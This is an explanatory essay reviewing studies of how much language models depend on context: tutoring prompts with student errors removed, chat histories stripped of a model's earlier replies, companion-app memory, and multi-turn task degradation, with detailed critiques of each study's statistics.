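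*The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this idea to two current speech models, MOSS and MiMo. In one test conversation, a speaker says that a backpack is orange and a suitcase is purple. Changing the backpack's colour should change the answer to a question about the backpack but not to one about the suitcase. On 2,048 counterfactual pairs with questions about the changed detail, pair accuracy was 76.5% for MOSS and 93.3% for MiMo. When the question was about the unchanged detail, MOSS chose the option that belonged to the other object or event 15.1% of the time, and MiMo did so 5.3% of the time.

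## Removing the student's mistakes from a tutor's prompt

In tutoring, it is fairly clear that advice about what to do next should usually take account of the student's mistakes. *Intelligent tutoring systems*, an older kind of teaching software, use rules to check each step a student takes and choose feedback to match. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether language models adapt in a similar way. They deleted information about the student from the prompt and measured how much the reply changed.

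### Five removals

In an earlier pilot study, ten students solved problems in Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for linear equations, while a parent helped. Borchers and Shou took 75 scenarios, each covering 30 seconds, from the logs and had language models suggest messages for the parent to send.

Each prompt contained the current equation, the chat between student and parent, and five other components:

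- the correct steps the student had taken
- the incorrect steps
- the next step that Lynnette suggested
- the skills involved in the current step, such as dividing by a constant
- any hints that Lynnette had displayed

The researchers removed one component at a time from each prompt, which gave six versions including the original. They ran every version once on each of three 2024 models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o) and collected 1,350 replies.

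Removing a component doesn't always remove the information in it. In the paper's example chat, the student asks why a step is incorrect and the parent answers that a division is missing. Deleting the list of incorrect steps would leave that exchange in the prompt. A hint can also overlap with the suggested next step. If a student had made no mistakes, there was nothing to delete. These cases all make the models' reactions look smaller.

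### Measuring the change

To compare replies by meaning instead of wording, Borchers and Shou converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Theirs had 3,072 numbers. The cosine distance between two embeddings u and v is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The paper's formula omits the "1 −", so it gives similarity, but the results make more sense if larger values mean less similar replies.

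A randomization test then determined whether the change was larger than chance would produce. For the incorrect steps, it worked as follows.

1. For each scenario, measure the distance between the reply to the full prompt and the reply to the prompt without the incorrect steps. Average the 75 distances.
2. Mix all 150 replies together, pair them at random, and average the 75 new distances.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times.
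4. Find the share of these shuffled averages that are at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

The effect size is

d = (real average − mean of shuffled averages) / (standard deviation of shuffled averages)

Borchers and Shou call this Cohen's d, but it is closer to a z-score. Unlike Cohen's d, it tends to get further from zero as the number of scenarios grows, because averages over more scenarios vary less.

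### One significant reaction in fifteen tests

The table shows the effect size for each removal, with the p-value in brackets.

| Removed component | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect steps | −1.21 (.904) | 2.36 (.035) | 0.33 (.293) |
| Correct steps | −1.86 (.997) | 0.19 (.304) | −1.66 (.995) |
| Suggested next step | −0.75 (.775) | −1.39 (.997) | −1.68 (.999) |
| Skills | −2.00 (.998) | −1.37 (.994) | −1.90 (.998) |
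| Hints | −1.97 (.999) | −1.88 (.999) | −2.16 (.999) |

The only statistically significant change was in Llama3-70B's replies when incorrect steps were removed. That result is weak, because a standard correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below .0033. Borchers and Shou concluded that most of the models adapted very little, and that tutoring by language models was unlikely to match the benefits of intelligent tutoring systems unless it improved.

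The team also used a classifier from earlier research on tutor training to judge whether the replies were sound teaching. It approved 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors, 55% of GPT-4o's and 47% of Llama3-70B's. The lowest rating therefore went to the only model that reacted to the removal of mistakes, and the highest to the smallest model, which did not react significantly to any removal. The margins of error were 11 to 14 points, so Llama3-8B's lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. Llama3-8B also gave the requested three suggestions only 35% of the time, and one of its replies broke down into repetitions of "but".

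The ratings are less surprising given what this research group counts as a good response. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) used a similar standard, under which a tutor should guide students to find their own mistake without drawing direct attention to it. An open question can meet this standard whatever the mistake was. For a student stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, Llama3-8B suggested "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x," which is close to generic because it would suit almost any equation. Llama3-70B asked about adding or subtracting the 2, and GPT-4o recommended cancelling constants before dividing.

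In another scenario, a student working on 2x + 1 = 5x + 10 asked about dividing by 2 or 5, which was the wrong approach. GPT-4o suggested asking why one would divide. Borchers and Shou thought a broader question about the student's approach would have been better, although GPT-4o's question was more closely tied to what the student had said. If an open question is good teaching after many different mistakes, a tutor that keeps asking it isn't necessarily insensitive to context.

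### What the shuffle compares

The negative effect sizes don't show that the models ignored the deleted information either. Each real pair contains two replies about the same student and equation, but the random pairs in the test's second step usually join replies from different scenarios, because a reply has only a 1 in 149 chance of being paired with its own counterpart. The shuffled averages therefore measure roughly how much replies differ between scenarios, and a removal gets a positive effect size only if it changes replies by more than that.

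Here is an invented example with two tutors.

| Average distance between replies | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Same full prompt, run twice | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Full prompt against prompt without the mistakes | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Random pairs after shuffling | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the shuffled averages have a standard deviation of 0.01, both tutors get an effect size of (0.47 − 0.50) / 0.01 = −3 and a p-value of about .999. But removing the mistakes changed Tutor A's replies about three times as much as rerunning the same prompt did, while it changed Tutor B's no more than a rerun did. The published test gives both tutors the same result because it doesn't use the first row.

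A p-value of .999 means that almost every shuffled average was larger than the real one. So replies to the same scenario were more alike than replies to different scenarios, as one would expect from any tutor that takes account of the equation.

Borchers and Shou write that a model will give different, though similar, replies to the same prompt. They meant their test to allow for this, but they report no repeated runs. Their null hypothesis, that replies stay about the same without the deleted component, is reasonable, but shuffling across scenarios doesn't test it. If removing a component has no effect, the tutor's replies to a student with and without it are interchangeable with each other, but not with replies about another student's equation.

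No published critique seems to have made this point about the study. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 tutoring studies, cites the study as evidence of limited sensitivity to student errors and doesn't discuss the null hypothesis.

The test can still detect one kind of reaction, where removing the mistakes changes most replies in the same way, for example from correction to encouragement. The real pairs can then end up further apart than the random ones, because about half of the random pairs join two replies to the same version of the prompt. Llama3-70B's result of 2.36 may reflect such a change.

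GPT-4o's effect size was 0.33 when the student's incorrect steps were removed and between −1.66 and −2.16 when any of the other four components was removed. If GPT-4o had ignored all five components, the effect sizes should have been similar, because they involve the same scenarios and the same amount of resampling noise. The difference suggests that GPT-4o did react to the student's mistakes, although one reply per prompt is too few to be sure.

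### Repeated runs as the baseline

The remedy needing the fewest extra replies would have been to run each full prompt once more, which would have added 225 replies to the 1,350. Researchers could then compare the original reply with the rerun and with the reply to the shortened prompt. If removing the mistakes has no effect, the rerun and the reply to the shortened prompt are interchangeable, so the test can swap them at random within each scenario instead of shuffling replies across scenarios. This test would distinguish Tutor A from Tutor B.

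Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a fuller method that works for a single scenario. They draw several replies to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one. They then compare the similarity between the two groups with the similarity among the original replies, and shuffle only these replies to see how large a difference chance would produce. With ten replies to each version, there are 184,756 ways to split the 20 into two groups of ten. The method can't work with one reply to each version, because it needs at least two original replies to compare. Ten replies to every prompt in the tutoring study would have meant 13,500 replies.

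Repeated runs can also make a test too sensitive. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) notes that conventional tests often find a significant change after a rewording that preserves a question's meaning, so it includes harmless rewordings in the null hypothesis. For a tutor, one could rephrase the list of incorrect steps, or replace it with irrelevant text of the same length. Removing the list would count as having an effect only if it changed the reply more than these alterations did.

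### Giving the tutor the wrong diagnosis

Few studies check whether a tutor's replies depend on information about the student. In 14 of the 88 studies surveyed by Adak and colleagues, the tutor chose its actions based on an explicit estimate of the student's knowledge or difficulties. They argue that researchers who supply such an estimate should also show, by ablation or a controlled counterfactual, that it changes what the tutor does.

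*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as tutors. Each tutor was told either the student's actual misconception or a deliberately wrong one. A language model played the student and tried a new problem after the tutoring. Its success rate was nearly the same whichever misconception the tutor was given, and the paper found little evidence that the tutors reliably used the information.

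This measures the tutor's replies only indirectly. Generic tutoring may have been enough to help the student regardless of the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered too easily. A tutor could also have rejected the false diagnosis because the student's answer contradicted it, which would be a sensible use of the conversation.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) reverses the test by varying the feedback given to simulated students. Seven models played students whose wrong answers came from a particular misconception, which the prompt didn't name. On arithmetic problems, Llama3.3-70B corrected its answer 91% of the time after feedback about the right misconception, 89% after feedback about a different one, and 73% when told only that the answer was wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 96%, 94% and 93%. These students mostly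 solved the problem again using the model's own knowledge, so their success is weak evidence of whether a tutor addressed the error. Fine-tuning made smaller models more selective, which could make them more useful for testing tutors.

Lee and colleagues also had their five models judge whether a student's answer contained a mistake, with and without the earlier conversation. The conversation affected the models' judgments, but not in a useful way. As they received more of it, the average share of answers they called incorrect rose from 56% to 80%. They recognized more of the wrong answers, but the share of correct answers they recognized fell from 44% to 20%. This looked like an improvement on two datasets that contained only wrong answers, but on a third, where 75% of the answers were correct, all five models did worse with the full conversation.

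### Following the student's approach

Cen and Sonkar (2026), in *MUSE*, examined tutors' replies directly, using 150 programming problems that each had three valid solutions of differing efficiency. A simulated student gave either correct or faulty reasoning for a solution other than the one the tutor had first favoured, and an LLM judge decided which solution the tutor's next reply supported. Four current open models supported the student's approach in 28% to 59% of conversations, depending on the model and the conditions. Fine-tuning one of them, Gemma 4 12B, on examples of supportive tutoring raised its rate of support from 51% to 61% when the student's reasoning was correct, and from 42% to 60% when it was faulty.

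The score does not measure context dependence. General advice that fits any solution counts as support, so a tutor that gave everyone the same general advice would score 100%. A reply can also fail even when it clearly depends on what the student said. In one conversation, the student had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and proposed comparing each number with all the later ones. Llama 3.3 70B replied that this would take too many comparisons and asked about storing the numbers already seen. The reply steered the student away from a valid solution, but its objection was specific to that solution.

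Two prompts that differ only in the student's mistake could test more directly whether the tutor's reply depends on that mistake. Suppose one student turns 2x + 4 = 6 into x + 4 = 3, forgetting to divide the 4, and another turns it into 2x = 10, adding 4 on the right instead of subtracting it. If both prompts ask the tutor to explain what went wrong, the two explanations should differ, and a generic reply would explain neither mistake.

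## Removing the model's own earlier replies from real chats

Chat programs normally send the whole conversation back to the model with every new message, and much of that text is the model's own replies. It is not clear how much the model needs them. Huang and colleagues removed or shortened these replies in real chats and compared the answers that followed.

### Five versions of the history

The chats came from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, and ShareLM combines conversations with language models from several sources. The team kept English conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges (a user message and its reply) with at least one word from a list of maths and coding terms. The list included "program" and "function", so it also matched some chats about policy and literature. The team then drew a few hundred of these conversations at random.

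Four models answered each user message after the first: the open models Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 4, 8 and 20 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2, then a leading commercial model. In each comparison, GPT-5 received the whole conversation and two replies in random order, one written with the full history and one with a reduced history. It chose a winner or a tie on *quality* (how clearly and accurately the reply addressed the current message) and, separately, on *staying on topic*.

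| Reduced history | What the model received besides the new message | Result against the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | All earlier user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply by the model being tested | Matched it for all four models on topic and three on quality |
| Last exchange | The previous user message and its reply | Matched it for all four models on topic and three on quality |
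| Placeholders | All earlier user messages, with "Response provided" in place of each reply | Similar on topic, modestly worse on quality |
| Nothing | Nothing | Matched it for no model on either |

The summaries and the last exchange often did as well as the full history, with about one-eighth of the text. Deleting the whole history clearly made the replies worse, so the models used the conversation, but they often didn't need the full text of their earlier replies.

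The last exchange was often enough partly because many messages (40%, as labelled by Claude Haiku 4.5) refer to nothing older. The last reply can also include older material. For example, if a user has spent six messages improving a program, the latest reply may contain the whole program with every earlier change.

Replacing the model's earlier replies with summaries often worked better than keeping them in full. The new replies were about 25% shorter at the median, and the team found that models with the full history tended to repeat old material. In one chat, a user asked why a method for training neural networks divides by a certain quantity, then asked whether this would slow the network down when it was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters and listed eight points, only two of which addressed the new question. Its reply with summaries was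 3,754 characters long and kept to the question.

Two details of the setup may have favoured the reduced histories. The prompt with placeholders included an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message, which the full-history prompt apparently lacked. The team also capped Qwen3-4B's output at 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5 noted that some of this model's replies stopped mid-sentence. Such a cap would favour histories that lead to shorter replies.

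### How many messages needed the history

GPT-5 also sorted the user messages into three groups. It labelled 36.4% as self-contained turns, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example". The remaining 33.1% were follow-ups without such feedback, such as "And does George like it too?"

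For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models that did worse overall without their earlier replies, Huang and colleagues compared the full history with one that replaced those replies with placeholders. The two histories did about equally well on self-contained turns. The full history did better on follow-ups, but the placeholder version still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30% for GPT-5.2.

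The team attributes these wins partly to follow-ups that a model can answer from the user's messages alone. In one chat, the user listed 18 disks and asked for a storage plan, then asked for a revised plan that put redundancy first and performance last. A model can write the revised plan without seeing the old one because the user's messages contain both the disks and the new priorities. Another user, however, asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the reply that listed them.

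Still, each version would win some comparisons through resampling noise alone, so a win rate of 30% or 40% doesn't mean that that share of follow-ups was better off without the earlier replies.

The 36.4% figure is also uncertain. GPT-5 was instructed not to label a message self-contained if it had any sign of dependence, such as an unclear pronoun, a correction or a reference to a numbered item. But a message can depend on the history without containing any of these signs, like the request for dessert recipes after the mention of a nut allergy.

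One of the paper's examples of standalone questions has a similar problem. A user asks whether the temperature setting affects the probability calculations for the next token, and then asks almost the same question again. Each question can be answered alone, but someone who repeats a question probably doubts or didn't understand the first answer, and a good reply would take that into account.

The share will also differ in other kinds of conversation. This sample left out chats of fewer than 5 or more than 10 exchanges and favoured technical subjects.

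### Context pollution

Sometimes a reply depended on the model's earlier replies in a way that made it worse. Huang and colleagues call it *context pollution* when errors, fabrications and habits of style spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones.

Their main example concerns UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for plotting complex data in two dimensions. GPT-5.2 wrote code for a UMAP plot that measured the distance between data points with the Jaccard metric, which suits data made up of yes/no labels. The user later wrote "Use TSNE instead". GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard metric in the new code when the UMAP code was in its history, but left the metric out when the UMAP code was removed. The judge gave the first reply 3 out of 10 and the second 8.

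The paper calls the Jaccard metric a bug on the grounds that it is incompatible with t-SNE in scikit-learn, the Python library that the code used. This is doubtful, since scikit-learn's documentation allows that metric for t-SNE. The user asked only for a different method, so they may have wanted to keep the metric.

A chat about novels with child narrators is a clearer case. Qwen3 wrote a paper that listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, though both have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract. The model included both novels in the abstract when its earlier reply was in the history, and neither when that reply was removed.

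A user's correction may remove only some of the errors a model carries over from its earlier replies. In a chat about a charting library, GPT-5.2 invented the locations of several components. The user said the code was wrong and supplied the right function names. GPT-5.2 agreed and adopted the names but kept the invented locations, which the user hadn't mentioned.

This example suggests that a model can accept what the user says and still rely too much on its own replies. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, by Pan, Fan and colleagues, tested whether 52 models favoured information from the user's messages or the assistant's. Commercial models favoured the user to varying degrees, and open models trained to follow instructions favoured the user significantly. Models' overreliance on their own replies is therefore not a general preference for their own words over the user's.

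The frequency of context pollution is harder to estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 14.3% of turns, but it read only conversations with the full history, so it couldn't check whether each error would have disappeared without the earlier replies. The published examples don't show how common it is either, because the team looked for them among cases where the reply written without the earlier ones scored much higher, and some of those differences could be due to chance.

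### What similar quality leaves open

As in Tannenbaum's experiment with summaries, replies of similar quality may still differ in ways that matter to the user. The user with the disks asked for a revision, and a model that can't see the old plan may change parts the user had already accepted.

The judge can also reward a reply for discussing text that the model wasn't given. In one chat, Qwen3 explained how to call a function inside another function in Python, and the user wrote "Reflect on your response". With the explanation in its history, the model wrote another tutorial and scored 3 out of 10. With only the placeholder, it made general points about nested functions, presented them as a reflection on its answer, and scored 7. The first reply was poor, but the second couldn't have assessed the explanation because the model didn't have it.

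To check GPT-5's judgments, one of the researchers scored 60 of the comparisons between full history and placeholders, and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 54 cases and on staying on topic in 55. This agreement is good, but it comes from one person on the team, and with 60 cases the true agreement rate on quality could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

The team also worried that the earlier replies might influence the judge, so it repeated the comparison with a judge that saw only the user's earlier messages. With this judge, the versions without earlier replies did about as well as the full history or better. Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing the old replies may have biased the original judge towards the full history. But a judge that can't see them may also miss real losses. For example, if a user wrote "The second one is not working", the judge can't check whether the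 model replaced the right reference.

A separate problem is that other models wrote the replies in the original chats. GPT-5.2 might gain little from an old ChatGPT answer but benefit from its own. The team therefore ran another version that put each model's own replies in its history. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, leaving the replies out now worked better than keeping them.

This makes it unlikely that the main result depends on the replies having come from other models, but the check has its own weakness. The users' messages were still responses to the original replies, a mismatch that only live conversations could avoid. If a user complains about a bug that the new model never wrote, the model's own code could be misleading, and leaving it out might help for that reason alone.

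To decide when to keep the model's earlier replies, the team trained a classifier to predict when the judge would prefer the full history, using features such as the type of message and the length and content of the conversation. Its predictions were weak (F1 score of 0.61). When the classifier decided whether GPT-5.2 received its earlier replies, the results were at least as good as with the full history in 91.6% of turns and used 37.7% fewer tokens. But the 91.6% includes ties, and turns in which the classifier kept the full history were presumably automatic ties.

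### Five contexts for personal messages

Other conversations go on for months, and a message may refer to something much older than the last few exchanges. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (*RealCompanion*, 2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. They rewrote the messages to protect the participants' privacy.

For each of 1,533 user messages, a language model wrote a reference reply and recorded which earlier messages and facts about the user it had used. Another model then answered the same message under five conditions, and an LLM judge scored the content of each answer against the reference from 0 to 2.

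| What the model received besides the new message | Average score, all messages | Average of the ten people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.431 | 1.286 |
| Three preceding messages | 1.622 | 1.587 |
| Ten preceding messages | 1.625 | 1.584 |
| Ten earlier messages found by keyword search | 1.426 | 1.352 |
| The messages recorded as needed | 1.763 | 1.736 |

The choice of earlier messages mattered more than the number included. Including the last three helped, but including the last ten added almost nothing more. Messages found by keyword search did about as badly as no history in the overall average, though slightly better in the average of the ten people's scores. In a fairer comparison, where both sets had the same heading and were in chronological order, the keyword-search messages scored 0.189 below the ten preceding messages.

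Of the 1,533 messages, 1,169 were a random sample. The team added the other 364, which referred to something outside the current thread, so the full set doesn't represent ordinary use. In the random sample, about 86% of messages referred to something in the current thread, 10% to nothing earlier, and 3.4% to something outside the thread. Companion messages therefore seem to depend on recent turns more often than messages in the technical chats from WildChat and ShareLM, although the two teams used different definitions. When a message needed older material, the oldest message it needed was typically 2,157 messages back.

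In the random sample, replacing the last three messages with the recorded ones raised the score by 0.108. Behnam and colleagues calculate that 96% of this gain came from messages that needed nothing outside the current thread. But these messages made up about 97% of the sample, so the average gain was about the same whether or not a message needed something outside the thread.

This suggests that much of the gain had little to do with memory. The reference replies drew on the same recorded messages, so a model that received those messages could match the references more easily. The prompts in the two conditions also had different headings. The clearest evidence for using older material comes from 167 messages whose reference replies relied on it, where the recorded messages raised the score by 0.455.

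These figures come from one app and ten people, two of whom account for 73% of the messages. The judge's agreement with people on the graded scale was only moderate, at 0.545 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The companion data also suggest that it is hard to tell when a message needs older material. A model given each message and the three before it did little better than chance. It correctly flagged 6 of the 40 messages in the random sample that needed something outside the thread, and wrongly flagged 40 others.

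Giving a model the chat history can lead it to use that history unnecessarily. The team tested 554 messages that needed nothing earlier. Without any history, the model never brought up the past. When it received ten earlier messages chosen without regard to the new one, it did so in 60.8% of replies. When the prompt's heading for messages found by keyword search was "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", the share of replies that used the past rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, even where nothing from the past was needed.

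## Editing one earlier reply and replaying the conversation

Real chats rarely have a single right answer, so Huang and colleagues had to ask a language model whether replies got better or worse when the earlier replies were removed. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used such tasks to compare models' answers when a user gave all the information at once and when the user revealed it over several messages. A 2026 study then took the conversations with several user messages and edited the models' replies, first all together and then one at a time.

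### The same task in one message or in pieces

In one of the tasks, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long it will take him to have 60. Jay gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. When the task is split across several messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and, last, that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably say 3 hours, and then has to abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

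Laban and colleagues prepared 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software ("actions"), solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and fitting it to the conversation. The team ran 15 models ten times on each version of each task. Scores averaged 39% lower when the information came in pieces. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 with the original instruction would score about 55.

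The main control put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models scored 95% as high with this list as with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm when the pieces arrived together. The team had partly ensured this by discarding tasks on which models' scores with the list, in its original order or shuffled, fell below 80% of their scores with the original.

Two further versions repeated the user's information. The table shows average scores on the four kinds of task with right or wrong answers.

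| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Pieces, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything GPT-4o needed, yet the model scored 14 points lower than when it received the list with no conversation before it. Trouble finding facts scattered across the history can't explain this difference, so something else in the earlier conversation must have made the answers worse.

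The scoring makes the drop look smaller. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that they credited each conversation with its best answer, so a model could make several attempts when it received the task in pieces but only one when it received the whole task at once. They also found that warning the models that the conversation would probably have several turns and leave things unspecified raised scores by only about 1%.

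The team attributes most of the drop to unreliability rather than a loss of ability. It measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When tasks were given in pieces, ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. However, on a task with a right or wrong answer, the 90th percentile stays at 100 as long as at least two of the ten runs succeed, so a model that went from ten successes to three would show no loss of ability.

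The simulated conversations also differ from real ones, in which users don't always reveal one fact at a time and may never supply everything the model needs. But in a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the user split the task into only two messages. The kind of task matters more than the number of messages. When the user gave the models a German document to translate into English two sentences at a time, neither did worse, presumably because later sentences rarely require changes to the earlier translation.

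Most of the 15 models are now old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this concern in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* but gave the paper an award, judging that its conclusions still applied to the best models. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar problem in questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents.

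### When the answer should stay the same

A counterfactual pair tests whether a reply changes when it should. The comparison between one message and several tests for *invariance*, meaning that the answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Jay needs 5 hours however the user delivers the facts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, call this requirement *canonical-context consistency* and write it as

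π(y|h(q)) ≈ π(y|c(q))

Here q is the task, c(q) is the complete prompt, h(q) is a conversation that supplies the same information in pieces, and π(y|...) is the probability the model gives to a final answer y. The formula compares probabilities because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It applies only once the user has supplied all the information, so the model may still answer differently before then.

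To find where the two versions diverge, Lin and colleagues give the model the same beginning of an answer, s, after each version and compare its predictions for the next token:

Ψ(q,s) = Σ π(v|h(q),s) log [π(v|h(q),s) / π(v|c(q),s)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The logarithm compares probabilities after two histories, much as the measure from machine translation does. A large value in translation showed that a system was using the context, whereas here it shows that the way the user delivered the information affected the answer when it shouldn't have.

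A model can meet this requirement and still be wrong. It is consistent if its answer is 3 hours in both versions. It would also be consistent if its answer were 5 hours regardless of what the user wrote about melting, and we could detect that only by changing that fact.

The requirement also depends on the two versions containing the same information. They do in these simulations because the user always has the same set of facts. In a real chat, a user might accept part of a draft the model wrote earlier, and the final answer should then differ from one written from scratch.

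Lin and colleagues blame much of the inconsistency on *self-anchored drift*, in which a model guesses before it has all the facts and later relies on the guess. This is close to the context pollution that Huang and colleagues described in real chats. It also fits what Laban and colleagues had found in their maths and programming tasks, where models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. But this comparison can't show that guessing early caused the failures, because the models may have guessed early on some tasks and waited on others.

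Changing the replies is a better test. Lin and colleagues replaced each of Qwen3-8B's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and kept all the user's messages. This brought the model's predictions closer to those it made after the complete prompt.

They then trained the model so that, when it received a prompt in pieces over a conversation, it answered as a frozen copy of itself would answer the complete prompt. Its accuracy on maths problems in pieces rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy with the complete prompt stayed at 90.2%. It also improved on the other five kinds of task, although the training used only maths. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that another training method recovered 75% to 100% of the performance models lost when the information came in pieces. Much of the drop can therefore be avoided through training.

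### Replacing all the earlier replies

Li and colleagues, who replaced models' replies with "Acknowledged", measured how much those replies affect the final score. They tested five models, from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on 627 tasks of the same six kinds. They set the temperature to 0 and scored only the final reply, from 0 to 1. Giving the information in pieces lowered every model's average score, by between 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

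The team then took the completed conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The five models had lost 0.186 on average when the information came in pieces, so replacing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

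The average combines large effects in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that the earlier replies cause only a seventh of the problem. The change raised scores by 0.223 on tasks involving commands for other software but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. It helped four of the models but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.149. On tasks with right or wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

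Some of those reversals would probably have happened even if the team had rerun the final reply without changing anything. The average gain of 0.027 is more trustworthy than the count of rescued failures because it includes both conversations that had gone well and those that had gone badly. In such a sample, chance should improve about as many scores as it worsens.

In the length-matched control, repeating "Acknowledged" to fill the original length gave almost the same gain as using it once. But the 95% interval for the difference is −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have had a modest effect. Using "Acknowledged" once gave a gain of 0.069, larger than the 0.027 in the full set, but the control's smaller sample makes the 0.069 estimate uncertain (interval 0.024 to 0.115).

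### Turn Surgery

Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, because replacing all of them can't show which ones mattered. They call this procedure *Turn Surgery*.

1. Take a conversation in which the model did worse than it had with the complete prompt, and choose one of its replies before the last.
2. Replace that reply with "Acknowledged" and leave everything before it unchanged.
3. Send the user's next recorded message and let the model write a new reply. Continue in this way to the end of the conversation.
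4. Score the final reply and compare it with the original score.
5. Go back to the original conversation and do the same with each of the other earlier replies.

On tasks with right or wrong answers, a conversation qualified if the model had succeeded when given the complete prompt and failed when given it in pieces. On captions and summaries, the score had to be at least 0.10 lower when the prompt came in pieces. In total, 977 conversations qualified. Before seeing the effect of any edit, the team selected up to eight for each combination of model and kind of task, 237 in all. They obtained results for 1,440 edits, about six per conversation.

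In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the score, and in 100 of those, more than one did. Of the 157 conversations with right or wrong answers, 76 (48.4%) had at least one edit that turned the failure into a success. When every conversation is weighted equally, 31.5% of single edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The average gain was 0.148.

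The 63.7% figure combines two very different results. Of the 151 improved conversations, 76 had right or wrong answers and 75 were captions or summaries. At least one edit therefore raised the score in 94% of the 80 caption and summary conversations, compared with 48.4% of the others. Captions and summaries are scored on a continuous scale, so slightly different wording can raise the score a little. Ignoring changes of 0.01 or less removes only three of the 151 conversations, but a gain of 0.02 would still count.

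The study found no reliable way to tell in advance which replies to replace. A reply's distance from the final message had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it. In Qwen3-14B, the model's attention to a reply didn't distinguish helpful edits from those that changed nothing. Helpful edits altered the model's internal state at later user messages slightly more, but a researcher can measure this only after making the edit.

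### Selected failures and repeated attempts

Turn Surgery starts from conversations that went badly. Some of them failed by chance and would have succeeded on a rerun, so improvement is likely even if the edits do nothing. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent chance failures, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature 0, unreliability was about 30 points when the information came in pieces and 3 when the model received the original instruction.

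The selection also makes harm impossible to observe on tasks with right or wrong answers. All 157 of these conversations started with a score of zero, so an edit could not lower the score. The harmful edits must therefore all have come from the 80 captions and summaries, so the comparison of 31.5% helpful edits with 10.8% harmful ones looks more favourable than it should.

Trying several edits adds to the problem. Suppose that replacing a reply has no effect, but any replay of a failed conversation has a 10% chance of success. With six independent replays, the chance of at least one success is

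1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

This is almost the reported 48.4%. The real chance may be lower than 10%, and replays of the same conversation aren't fully independent. But the calculation shows that 48.4% means little without the same figure for replays with no edit.

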